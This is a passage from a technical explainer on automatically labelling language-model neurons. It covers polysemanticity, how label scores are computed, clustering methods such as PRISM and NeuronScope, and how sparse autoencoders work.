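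The detection score of the label "chess" depends heavily on where the activating inputs come from. If they come from the top examples, they are all about chess, and a careful judge gets a perfect score. If they come from all 1,600 activating passages, the judge recognises only 6% of them. It still correctly rejects all the non-activating passages, so its score is about (6% + 100%) / 2 = 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

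### The label stretches to cover everything

Showing the labeller examples from the full range of activations might not solve the problem, because the labeller still has to name a single concept. Fifteen activating passages chosen at random would include, on average, about one on chess, five on road transport and nine on cooking. The labeller might ignore the chess and road transport passages and write "cooking", or look for a label that covers all three, such as "everyday activities".

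The broader label fits all 1,600 activating passages, but it also fits many that don't activate the neuron. If it fits one passage in ten, it covers 100,000 passages, and the neuron's activation is zero on more than 98% of them. The label's simulation score is only 0.11, compared with 0.48 for "chess".

Vague labels are common. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found "related to" in more than 30% of the labels they examined, which GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. A lenient judge can make labels like these fit almost any result. But a vague label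 is not good evidence that a neuron has several meanings, because a labeller can be just as vague about a neuron with one meaning.

### The search ends too early

An interpretability agent can look beyond the top examples, but it still has to find the neuron's other meanings. Only 1,500 of the million passages are about road transport or cooking. An agent that tried 100 passages at random would have a 14% chance of finding at least one of these, and it would need to try about 2,000 for a 95% chance. The agent in *AnyBottle* can try at most 75 passages.

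Real neurons can have meanings as strange as HTTP requests or fragments of German words. An agent that has just seen twenty passages about chess has no particular reason to try either, though it might well try cooking, because agents choose inputs by subject.

Agents also tend to narrow their search, or stop, once they have a hypothesis that works, as GPT-4 did with the road transport function. Suppose an agent tests passages about a chess opening, a chess tournament, a game of draughts and a hand of poker, and only the two about chess activate the neuron. The agent becomes more confident in "chess" because all four results fit it, but they fit "chess, road transport or cooking" equally well. MAIA's confirmation bias is an extreme case of the same problem.

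The better strategy is to spend part of the budget on varied inputs that should not activate the neuron if the label is complete. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) similarly had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own label and then revise the label after seeing the activations. This improved the scores, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. But counterexamples tend to stay close to the label. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of the label "stop", for which a model might write counterexamples containing "don't stop" but none containing "won't stop". Such a model is even less likely to test inputs about cooking when the label is about chess.

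### The label changes with the dataset

If the passages came from traffic reports and recipes, with none about chess, the top 15 examples would all be about road transport. If they came only from cookbooks, the examples would all be about cooking. Three researchers using different datasets could each label the same neuron differently and have a consistent list of examples to support their label.

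Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem in BERT, a language model from Google (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They studied units in its final layer, which represents a whole sentence as 768 numbers. Each unit is one of these numbers, not an MLP neuron like the others in this discussion. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model and read the ten that activated each unit most.

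Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each set of examples alone looked like good evidence for a simple label.

Unit 221 was not unusual. The researchers examined 25 randomly chosen units, and two people read each list of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Pooling the datasets would often have hidden this. For 62% of dataset pairs, the ranges of a unit's top ten activations did not overlap, so a single top-ten list from both would have contained only sentences from the dataset with the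 stronger activations.

The study does not support the conclusion that a typical unit in BERT has two or three meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions in the 768-dimensional space, which nobody would expect to mean anything. Their main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, and they will have something in common even if the direction doesn't represent it. The datasets also occupy different parts of the space, so the neighbours differ between datasets. Some patterns may be imaginary too, since one reader found a pattern in 56% of cases while another found more than one per list.

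A label that changes with the dataset is incomplete or wrong, but counting the different labels does not give the number of meanings the unit has. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For an agent, that means testing the label "chess" on recipes and traffic reports as well as on the text that suggested it.

### GPT-4 labels 307,200 neurons

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI made the first attempt to label every neuron in a language model, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their scores became the usual baseline for later work, though GPT-4 is now far behind the best models.

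Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. GPT-4, acting as a one-pass labeller, then read the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short explanation. For the simulation score, a second copy of GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts.

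Most of the scores were poor. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, give the average as 0.15. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI described most of these well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". The method worked less well in later layers and in larger models.

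Bills and colleagues did not attribute all of this to polysemantic neurons. OpenAI's summary says a neuron may have no short explanation because it could represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. GPT-4's explanations were also too broad, which the paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with noticing first, and people still wrote better ones.

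A label's score depends on which excerpts are used to test it. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain no activations to predict. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together account for about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably include neither and so fail to confirm even a perfect label. Bills and colleagues therefore used "top-and-random" scoring, which combines five excerpts with high activations and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, say that this was also meant to show how well the method would work if polysemanticity were no longer a problem.

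Testing a label on five top passages and five random ones is reasonable, but the resulting score barely reflects weaker meanings. In the three-meaning example, the five top passages are all about chess, and there is a 99% chance that none of the five random ones is about road transport or cooking. In that case, the label "chess" predicts all ten correctly and scores 1, compared with 0.48 on the full million passages.

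### Retesting the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether the best of these labels held up on new inputs. They randomly chose 300 that scored at least 0.8 and tested each in two ways. To check whether the neuron responds to everything the label covers, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. They also checked whether the neuron responds to anything else, by searching a large body of text for tokens that activated it and using GPT-3.5 to judge whether each one fit the label.

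The first test measures precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, which averaged 0.64. The second measures recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the label, which averaged 0.50. So even for labels in the top 0.6%, about half of the inputs that activated the neuron did not fit the label.

The labels wrongly predicted some activations and missed others. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labelled as detecting four-digit years responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

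Omitting a neuron's second meaning from a label lowers recall but doesn't change precision. The label "chess", for example, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.06. The real labels had low precision as well, so missing meanings cannot be their only fault. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response. This is the right way to detect meanings that activate the neuron weakly, but it may also include weak activations that mean nothing.

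The paper shows how such labels could have earned high scores with an example of one that is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random excerpts will almost never include "2001", so the mistake does not affect the score. The paper's own test would catch it, because half of the sentences written to fit the label would contain "2001". Among the 300 labels, those with higher original scores did not do better in the retest (the correlation was −0.1), but all the original scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

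The researchers then tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tests for unit conversions, verb tenses and capital cities, on concepts that covered about 80,000 of the labels.

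Replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their labels usually changed the model's answers no more often than replacing those of randomly chosen neurons, except on numbers, where the labels helped somewhat. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant tokens worked much better, so some neurons in these layers do matter for the tasks. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer as expected. Even in the first layer, they needed the top 20% of neurons to account for 80% of the effect.

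This suggests that many neurons help represent one concept. Superposition would predict this, but it would also happen in a network that stores several copies of the concept. Either way, even an accurate label for one neuron may be little help in predicting what the model will do if someone changes that neuron.

### Which scores catch a missing meaning?

A score has to penalise labels that omit some of the neuron's meanings without rewarding labels that are too broad. The table applies several common scoring rules to three labels for the hypothetical neuron, the third of which is correct. It assumes that every judge applies the label correctly and predicts only whether the neuron will activate.

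| Scoring rule | "Chess" | "Everyday activities" | "Chess, road transport or cooking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 15 examples that fit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detection, activating inputs from the top | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Detection, activating inputs from all 1,600 | 53% | 95% | 100% |
| Average activation when the label fits, minus the average when it does not | 9.99 | 0.08 | 5 |
| Correlation, five top and five random passages | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
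| Correlation, all passages | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

Only the correlation over all passages is high for the correct label and much lower for both of the others. Detection with inputs from all 1,600 activating passages does lower the score of a label that leaves out meanings, but "everyday activities" still scores 95%, because nine out of ten random passages don't fit even that label.

The difference in average activation is the most misleading score here, because "chess" scores twice as high as the correct label. Adding true but weaker meanings to a label lowers the average, so an agent that tried to maximise this score would learn to leave them out. MAIA's test on real neurons uses a version of this score.

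Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared scoring rules more systematically in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They showed that nearly all of 19 published methods compare the neuron's activation on each input with whether the label fits that input. This let them test 18 scoring rules on the same neurons, in both vision and language models.

Two sanity checks test a rule for scoring how well a concept fits a neuron. The Missing Labels Test takes the correct concept for a neuron and randomly removes half of its labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test labels random additional inputs as fitting the concept until the number of labels doubles, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score. A rule passes if the score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

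Correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and two measures of overlap, F1 and IoU, all passed. Recall failed on labels that were too broad, because it didn't drop for any neuron. When half of the correct inputs were missing, precision dropped for only 46% of real neurons, the difference in average activation for 60%, and accuracy for 24%. Accuracy rarely drops because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the label, and the label counts as correct on all of them. In the three-meaning example, the label "chess" has an accuracy of 99.85%.

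Oikarinen and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron as an "OR" of several concepts, so a label that names only one of them is too specific. The Missing Labels Test represents this error by removing the label from inputs at random, but a labeller that reads the top examples leaves out the weakest meanings and keeps the strongest. Correlation with top-and-random sampling detects random removals quite well. Its score drops for 88% of real neurons, because about half of the top examples lose the label too. That is just short of the 90% needed to pass, though the rule fails mainly because it penalises broad labels too little. In the table, it gives "chess" a perfect score because that label covers every top example. A rule can therefore do fairly well on this test and still overlook the kind of meaning most likely to be missing. The researchers call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

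The same problem can affect the rules that passed, because F1 and IoU need a cut-off above which the neuron counts as active. The F1 of "chess" is 0.12 if every activation counts, but 1 if only the top 100 passages count. Even a good formula will miss the weaker meanings if the sample or the cut-off excludes them.

Generated inputs, like MAIA's tests, may also miss a meaning that no label mentions. Researchers know that the inputs they generated to fit a label contain its concept, but they usually don't know which other inputs contain it too. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing data, then combining the two, as Huang and colleagues did.

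Researchers can measure recall properly without much extra computation. They already run the whole dataset through the network once to find the top examples. They can then draw a few dozen activating inputs from different levels of activation and show only those to the judge. For the hypothetical neuron, ten passages from each of the levels 10, 6 and 4 would be enough to show that the label "chess" misses two-thirds of the neuron's meanings.

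### Mixed neuron, weak labeller or unfamiliar concept?

A low score can also have causes other than polysemanticity. The labeller may have missed an obvious pattern, the model that predicts activations may have misapplied a good label, or the neuron may respond to a single concept that is hard to put into words. The GPT-2 XL scores therefore arguably reflect GPT-4's performance as much as the properties of GPT-2's neurons.

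OpenAI found that larger explainer models produced better scores on average, so part of the shortfall must have come from the labeller. Lee and colleagues found that, on randomly chosen neurons, a simpler prompt raised GPT-3.5's average score from 0.10 to 0.12. The prompt made little difference to GPT-4, which scored about 0.12 with all five prompts they tried.

This plateau is only weak evidence that the neurons themselves set the limit. Every prompt used the same top-activating excerpts, so no wording could have revealed a meaning that was absent from them. GPT-3.5 also made all the predictions, whichever model wrote the labels. Lee and colleagues tested another group of neurons that had all scored above 0.35 in the original study, and these averaged only 0.23 with GPT-4's labels and the original prompt. Some drop is expected when researchers pick neurons for their high scores, but the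 weaker predictor probably contributed too.

Weaker meanings that the labeller missed cannot explain much of the low average either. With top-and-random scoring, missing them barely lowers the score, as the 1.00 for "chess" shows. An average of 0.15 means that the labels usually failed on the neurons' strongest activations. Those activations may already have mixed several meanings, but the labels may also have been bad, or they may have identified the right subject without predicting which words would activate the neuron. Even if all passages were scored, mixed meanings alone would produce such a low score only in an extreme case. If a neuron has k equally common and equally strong meanings, a correct label for one of them has a correlation of about 1/√k, so a score of 0.15 would require about 44 meanings.

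Stronger evidence comes from the inputs the label misses. If the activating inputs outside "chess" fall into clear groups, such as road transport and cooking, and a short label for each group correctly predicts new activating inputs, the neuron probably has several meanings. If a better labeller can replace "chess" with another single concept that covers all the activating inputs, the original labeller was at fault. If neither is true, the cause remains unclear. The missed inputs could be noise, or they may share something that people have no name for.

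*NeuronScope* provides some evidence of the first kind. It sorts a neuron's activations into groups and describes each group separately, and the resulting descriptions track the activations significantly better than single-pass descriptions do. A mixed neuron would produce this result, but so could a neuron that responds to one unfamiliar concept, because a list of familiar concepts can approximate an unfamiliar one. For example, "flowers or bicycle tyres" approximates a wheel-and-spoke pattern.

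An agent can tell those two cases apart by testing inputs for which the two explanations predict different responses. A neuron that detects the wheel-and-spoke pattern should also respond to a halved orange, a Ferris wheel and an open umbrella seen from above, while a neuron with two separate meanings should respond to none of them. But someone has to think of the shared pattern first. If every proposed pattern fails, a mixed neuron becomes more likely, but the neuron could still be detecting a pattern that nobody has thought of.

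Researchers can also examine the neuron's effect on the model's output, which Bills and colleagues' explanations left out. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could count sentences, and a label based only on inputs would be the same in both cases. For the three-meaning neuron, researchers could raise and lower its activation in passages about chess, road transport and cooking. If it promotes chess, vehicle and food words respectively, the case for three meanings is strong. If it promotes the same next word in all three, the neuron may have a single function that is not obvious from its inputs.

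## Can an agent describe a neuron by naming several concepts?

An agent can describe a neuron that responds to chess, road transport and cooking by naming all three concepts. FIND and MAIA both instruct the agent to list every concept a unit responds to, but it can only list the concepts it has found. Methods for mixed neurons therefore collect many inputs that activate the neuron, group similar ones, and have a language model describe each group separately.

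Sorting makes the labeller's task easier because one label no longer has to cover several unrelated subjects. The result still depends on which inputs the method collects, how it measures similarity, and how many groups it makes.

### Early attempts

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided a neuron's activations into several ranges and searched for a logical formula of concepts to fit each range. Earlier work of this kind had fitted a formula only to the highest activations.

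Describe-and-Dissect, a labeller for vision networks, can give a neuron several labels in plain English (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*). It captions the images that most activate the neuron and has GPT-3.5 turn the captions into five candidate concepts. An image generator then makes ten pictures of each candidate, and the method ranks the candidates partly by how strongly their pictures activate the neuron. It normally keeps only the top candidate, but for polysemantic neurons Bai and colleagues keep several of the top candidates and drop near-duplicates, meaning labels with a similarity above 0.81.

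Without any sorting in this version, GPT-3.5 has to find what most of the captions share, so each candidate is an attempt to describe the whole set of images. In one published example, the labels cover polka dots and metal textures, then add that the textures are mostly black and white, which is a detail of the same images rather than another meaning.

### Grouping inputs by why they activate the neuron

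Two inputs can activate a neuron equally strongly for different reasons, and the neuron's weights help to tell them apart. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, keeps the products of the neuron's inputs and weights as a list instead of adding them up, and calls this list the neuron embedding of the input:

e = h ⊙ w

Here h is the list of numbers the neuron receives, w is the list of its weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

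Suppose the weights are (3, 3, 0), and the input is (2, 0, 5) for a passage about chess and (0, 2, 5) for one about cooking. The products add up to 6 in both cases, so the activation is the same. The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.86, on a scale where 1 means two lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. The similarity is high mostly because both inputs have a large third number, which has no effect on the activation because its weight is 0. The neuron embeddings are (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0), with a similarity of 0, so they separate the passages completely.

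Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 Small, collecting up to 100 texts per neuron and merging similar ones into groups. Compared with grouping by the incoming numbers alone, the median distance within groups fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73. For one neuron, examples of a common meaning outnumbered examples of a rare one by almost 50 to 1, so anyone reading them in an ordinary list could easily have concluded that the neuron had a single meaning.

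But the method only finds meanings that appear in the texts it collects. Foote used texts that reached at least 75% of the neuron's highest known activation. For the three-meaning neuron from the previous section, with activations of 10, 6 and 4, that cut-off would leave only the chess texts.

*PURE* uses nearly the same idea for vision networks (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024). For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most, it calculates how much every neuron in the layer below contributed. In a simple layer, these contributions are the same products as in a neuron embedding. It then groups images with similar contributions and turns each group into a "virtual neuron" with its own examples. One neuron split into a virtual neuron for lipstick and another for wild boar. Dreyer and colleagues measured visual similarity with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and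 found these groups more coherent than groups based on activations in the neuron's own layer.

A later method, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), turns the groups into working parts of the network. It divides a neuron's incoming weights among several subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original neuron's output, so the network behaves as before. In the last layer of DINOv2, a vision network, a score for how well a single concept predicts a unit's activations rose from 10.5 for the original neurons to 34.1 for the subunits. The score covers weak activations as well as strong ones, so this increase is good evidence that the split separates something real. But the method still finds its groups among the strongest activations, so a meaning that never appears there gets no subunit.

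### How PRISM works

PRISM is the best-known method for giving a single neuron in a language model several descriptions. It groups texts by their content, without using the neuron's weights (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*).

They first run 512-token excerpts from a large collection of web text through the model and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% of excerpts, they take 1,000 at evenly spaced ranks. In the three-meaning example, the top 1% of the million passages contains 10,000 passages, so the method would take every tenth. The sample would include about 10 passages on chess, 50 on road transport and 100 on cooking. The other 840 do not activate the neuron and would only add noise, but the sample covers all three meanings, whereas the top 15 passages are all about chess.

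Because PRISM averages activations over the whole excerpt, it is more likely to pick up subjects that run through a text than a response to one word or phrase. An activation of 10 on a single token, with zeros elsewhere, averages about 0.02 over 512 tokens, which is lower than the average from a steady activation of 0.1 on every token.

Next, a text-embedding model converts each excerpt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the excerpts into k groups, and Kopf and colleagues always set k to five. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short description. The weaker models the researchers tried often wrote generic descriptions.

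OpenAI had listed one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM gives it several descriptions, including ones for quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To score a description, Gemini writes ten texts that contain the concept, and the researchers compare the neuron's average activation on these with its average on 1,000 random texts. The main score, the AUC, is the share of the 10,000 pairs of one concept text and one random text in which the concept text produces the higher activation. If this happens in 8,500 pairs, the AUC is 0.85. A useless description should get about 0.5. A second score divides the difference between the two average activations by the spread of activations on the random texts.

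The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity over all ten pairs of the five descriptions. Despite the name, a lower score means the neuron is more polysemantic.

### Five descriptions against one

Kopf and colleagues tested 60 units in each of four sets, 20 from each of three layers. Two sets contained neurons, and the other two contained features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They compared their method with the GPT-4 labels by Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL, and with a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that also uses each unit's effect on the model's output for the other sets. The table gives the AUC.

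| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma 2 SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

PRISM's best-of-five scores for neurons are much higher than the earlier method's scores, but PRISM gets five attempts and the earlier method gets one. In a control in the same paper, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons. These descriptions scored 0.52 on average, but the best of five scored 0.65, about as much as one real GPT-4 label.

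The fair comparisons are therefore 0.85 against 0.65 for the best of five, and 0.65 against 0.64 for a single description. PRISM's descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but a typical one is no better than a single label, and on Llama's neurons it is only slightly better than guessing. A better test would have been to generate five labels with the earlier method too, and keep the best.

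PRISM's scores are lower for SAE features than for neurons, but Kopf and colleagues tested the two in different models, so the scores don't support their inference that neurons give more reliable interpretations. Averaging activations over a long text may also suit SAE features poorly, since they are zero on most tokens.

The more basic problem is that neither the best nor the average score measures whether the five descriptions together cover what the neuron responds to. The next table shows this for the three-meaning neuron. It assumes that every passage fits exactly one concept, and that gardening and the other wrong concepts are each as common as cooking. The last column is the correlation over all passages if the judge predicts that the neuron activates whenever a passage contains any listed concept.

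| List of descriptions | Best AUC | Average AUC | Correlation of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Chess, road transport, cooking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Chess, road transport, cooking, gardening | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Chess and four wrong concepts | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The best AUC is perfect for all four lists, including the one with four wrong concepts. The average penalises wrong concepts but not missing ones. Only the correlation of the whole list falls for both wrong and missing concepts, so a longer list does not score better merely by covering more. Kopf and colleagues did not report a score of this kind.

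The PRISM paper did test how far down the range of activations the method works. Sampling from the top quarter of excerpts gave the same best-of-five score as sampling from the top 1%, 0.85. Sampling from the bottom quarter gave 0.69, hardly more than the 0.68 for descriptions of random sentences. So PRISM can use excerpts well below the usual top-activating examples, but it finds little or nothing in the bottom quarter.

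### How NeuronScope works

*NeuronScope* uses several language-model agents in sequence, and groups statements about the neuron instead of texts. The first agent, GPT-4o, reads the top-activating excerpts and writes long explanations that include every plausible cue. The second splits these explanations into single conditions, each a sentence that starts with "This neuron activates when". An embedding model and a clustering algorithm then group similar sentences, and the method keeps the most central one from each group.

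The last agent tries to improve each of these sentences. Each version gets a simulation score, based on how well its predictions correlate with the real activations on held-out texts. The agent sees its earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates. The best one goes into the next round, for up to five rounds.

The researchers tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The ranges in the table run over the four layers.

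| Model | Correlation before refinement | Correlation after refinement | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

Refinement raised the correlation by about 0.05 in Llama and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. The baseline in these tests was NeuronScope without the refinement step, although the paper presents the result as a gain over single-pass methods. Both versions name the same number of meanings, so the gain is evidence that feedback improves the wording of a description. The tests don't show whether several descriptions beat one.

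Part of it may also come from selection, because the method picks the best of up to 40 candidates and some will score well by luck. Testing the selected candidates on fresh texts would remove this effect, but the paper describes only one held-out set. It also does not explain how the scores of several descriptions combine into one score for the neuron.

The paper compares NeuronScope with an older outside method by printing both methods' descriptions of five Llama neurons, without scores. One neuron responds to the names of American towns, including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Rolla, Pullman and Orono. The older method described it as responding to the names of specific US cities, often near mentions of a university. NeuronScope gave it three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and the name of any town in the world. The third meaning includes the other two. All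 the towns listed have universities, so "American university towns" might describe everything the neuron responds to.

The final descriptions can also omit a meaning that was in the first explanation. GPT-4o first explained another neuron as responding to words such as "calculate" and "compute". All six final descriptions are about computer code, three of them about comments or the "#" sign, and none mentions calculation.

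NeuronScope's agents improve their descriptions using texts that someone else has chosen and never write a new input to test a hypothesis, so they are not interpretability agents in the full sense. An agent that could run experiments might have tried a text about a town with no university, or one that uses the word "calculate" outside code.

### How many meanings does a neuron have?

All of these methods need a rule for the number of groups. PURE mostly uses two, though Dreyer and colleagues found similar trends with three to five, and PRISM always uses five. A method with a fixed number must split even a neuron that has only one meaning. For example, PURE splits a neuron that responds to lines into two groups.

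Kopf and colleagues reply that this does little harm, because the five descriptions of such a neuron will be similar and the polysemanticity score will reflect that. In one example, nearly all of the five descriptions mention units of time. But the score doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has. Suppose two descriptions of the same meaning have a similarity of 0.9, and two of different meanings 0.3. A neuron with one meaning scores 0.9, and one with five meanings scores 0.3. A neuron with two meanings scores 0.54 if three descriptions cover one meaning and two cover the other, but 0.66 if the split is four to one.

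The score also depends on the descriptions being right. For Llama, the five descriptions of a neuron were often almost as different from each other as descriptions of random neurons. Llama's neurons might be extremely mixed, but a simpler explanation is that many of the descriptions were wrong, since their average AUC was 0.52 (chance is 0.5) and wrong descriptions of the same neuron usually differ.

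Five groups can also be too few. One PRISM description for a GPT-2 XL neuron lists avocados, gene studies, teriyaki chicken wings, reptile parasites and baked trout, among other things. Either the group it describes contains many meanings, or the group's texts share something that Gemini did not identify.

In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticise existing methods for relying on a fixed number of groups. NeuronScope and DUNE instead use algorithms that infer the number from the data, but such algorithms have settings of their own. In NeuronScope, two similar sentences are enough to form a group, which makes it easy to count one meaning twice. Foote's result depends on a distance threshold of 0.5, and one neuron in that paper has two separate groups that both concern numbers of events.

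The result also depends on what the method compares. PRISM groups whole excerpts by content, so a neuron that responds only to dates might get one group for sport and another for law. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that grouping by content is not always enough, because it ignores the mechanism that activates the unit. They group inputs by the earlier parts of the network that contributed to the activation, and let the algorithm find the number of groups. They studied features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP block with many rarely active units, rather than neurons. The average number of groups was 1.05 in the first layer they tested in Gemma 2 and 4.5 in layer 7. These numbers are not an exact count of meanings, since some groups seem to be variants of the same mechanism, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn against splitting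 too finely.

There may be no single right number of meanings for a neuron. Chess could count as one meaning, as two (openings and endgames), or as part of a broader one (games). A practical rule would be to add a description only if it improves the whole list's predictions of activations on new inputs. For the three-meaning neuron, the best single description has a correlation of 0.64, the best pair 0.86, and all three together 0.95. Splitting "cooking" into baking and frying leaves the correlation at 0.95, so under this rule the list would keep three descriptions.

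This rule would catch NeuronScope's overlapping towns, but not a list of familiar concepts that stands in for one unfamiliar concept. In the small check available, one of PRISM's researchers labelled the groups for six units without seeing Gemini's descriptions, and rated how varied they were. The ratings agreed well with the polysemanticity score, but a person and a model can miss the same unfamiliar concept.

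### Checks against known meanings

None of these papers reports a test on units with several meanings that the researchers knew in advance. Dreyer and colleagues leave evaluation in controlled settings to future work, and Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only proxies for whether a unit represents a single concept. Bai and colleagues did test Describe-and-Dissect on the last layer of an image classifier, but each neuron there has only one known meaning, its class. For the version that gives a neuron several labels, they provide only examples.

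*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* measures how closely a neuron's groups of images match object classes such as "dog" or "car". Matching several classes doesn't show that a neuron has several meanings, because a neuron that detects only fur would have groups that match "dog" and "cat" well.

Tests on real neurons cannot easily fill this gap. Oikarinen and colleagues argue against scoring labels by their similarity to a "correct" description, partly because a polysemantic neuron may not have a single correct one. Planted functions do have one, so FIND would show whether a method finds one meaning in each of its 140 single-concept functions and two in each of its 60 "A or B" functions. PRISM would produce five descriptions for every function, so the test would be whether they reduce to the right one or two concepts.

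## Do sparse-autoencoder features get better labels than neurons?

Researchers can label directions in activation space instead of naming several concepts for each neuron. If a layer stores its features as overlapping directions, each feature's direction should be easier to label than a polysemantic neuron, provided researchers can find it. They usually search with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions from the layer's activations.

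### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. It turns a layer's activations, x, into a longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Bricken and colleagues used this version:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are biases, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Each number in f is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results.

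Training minimises the average of this loss over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, which is zero if the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the SAE features. λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Every direction has a length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

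The penalty is smaller when an input is rebuilt from a few directions than from many. If the layer stores rare features as overlapping directions, a dictionary with one entry for each feature will usually have a low loss. The dictionary needs more entries than the layer has neurons, since otherwise it would have to merge or omit some features. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion sets of activations.

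A sparse autoencoder's loss, though, rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction and has no term for what a feature means. Researchers then have to label the features with the same methods they use for neurons.

### Three entries for two neurons

The two-neuron layer from the opening section shows how an SAE can separate meanings. The layer's three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), so each neuron responds to two of them. Suppose an SAE's dictionary has the same three directions. When only feature 3 is present, the SAE can rebuild the activations (0.7, 0.7) by using entry 3 at a strength of 1, or entries 1 and 2 at 0.7 each. Both are accurate, but the sparsity penalty is 1.4 times as large for the second option, so training favours entry 3.

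The encoder also has to activate the right entry. These hand-picked weights do that, where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of the two neurons:

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
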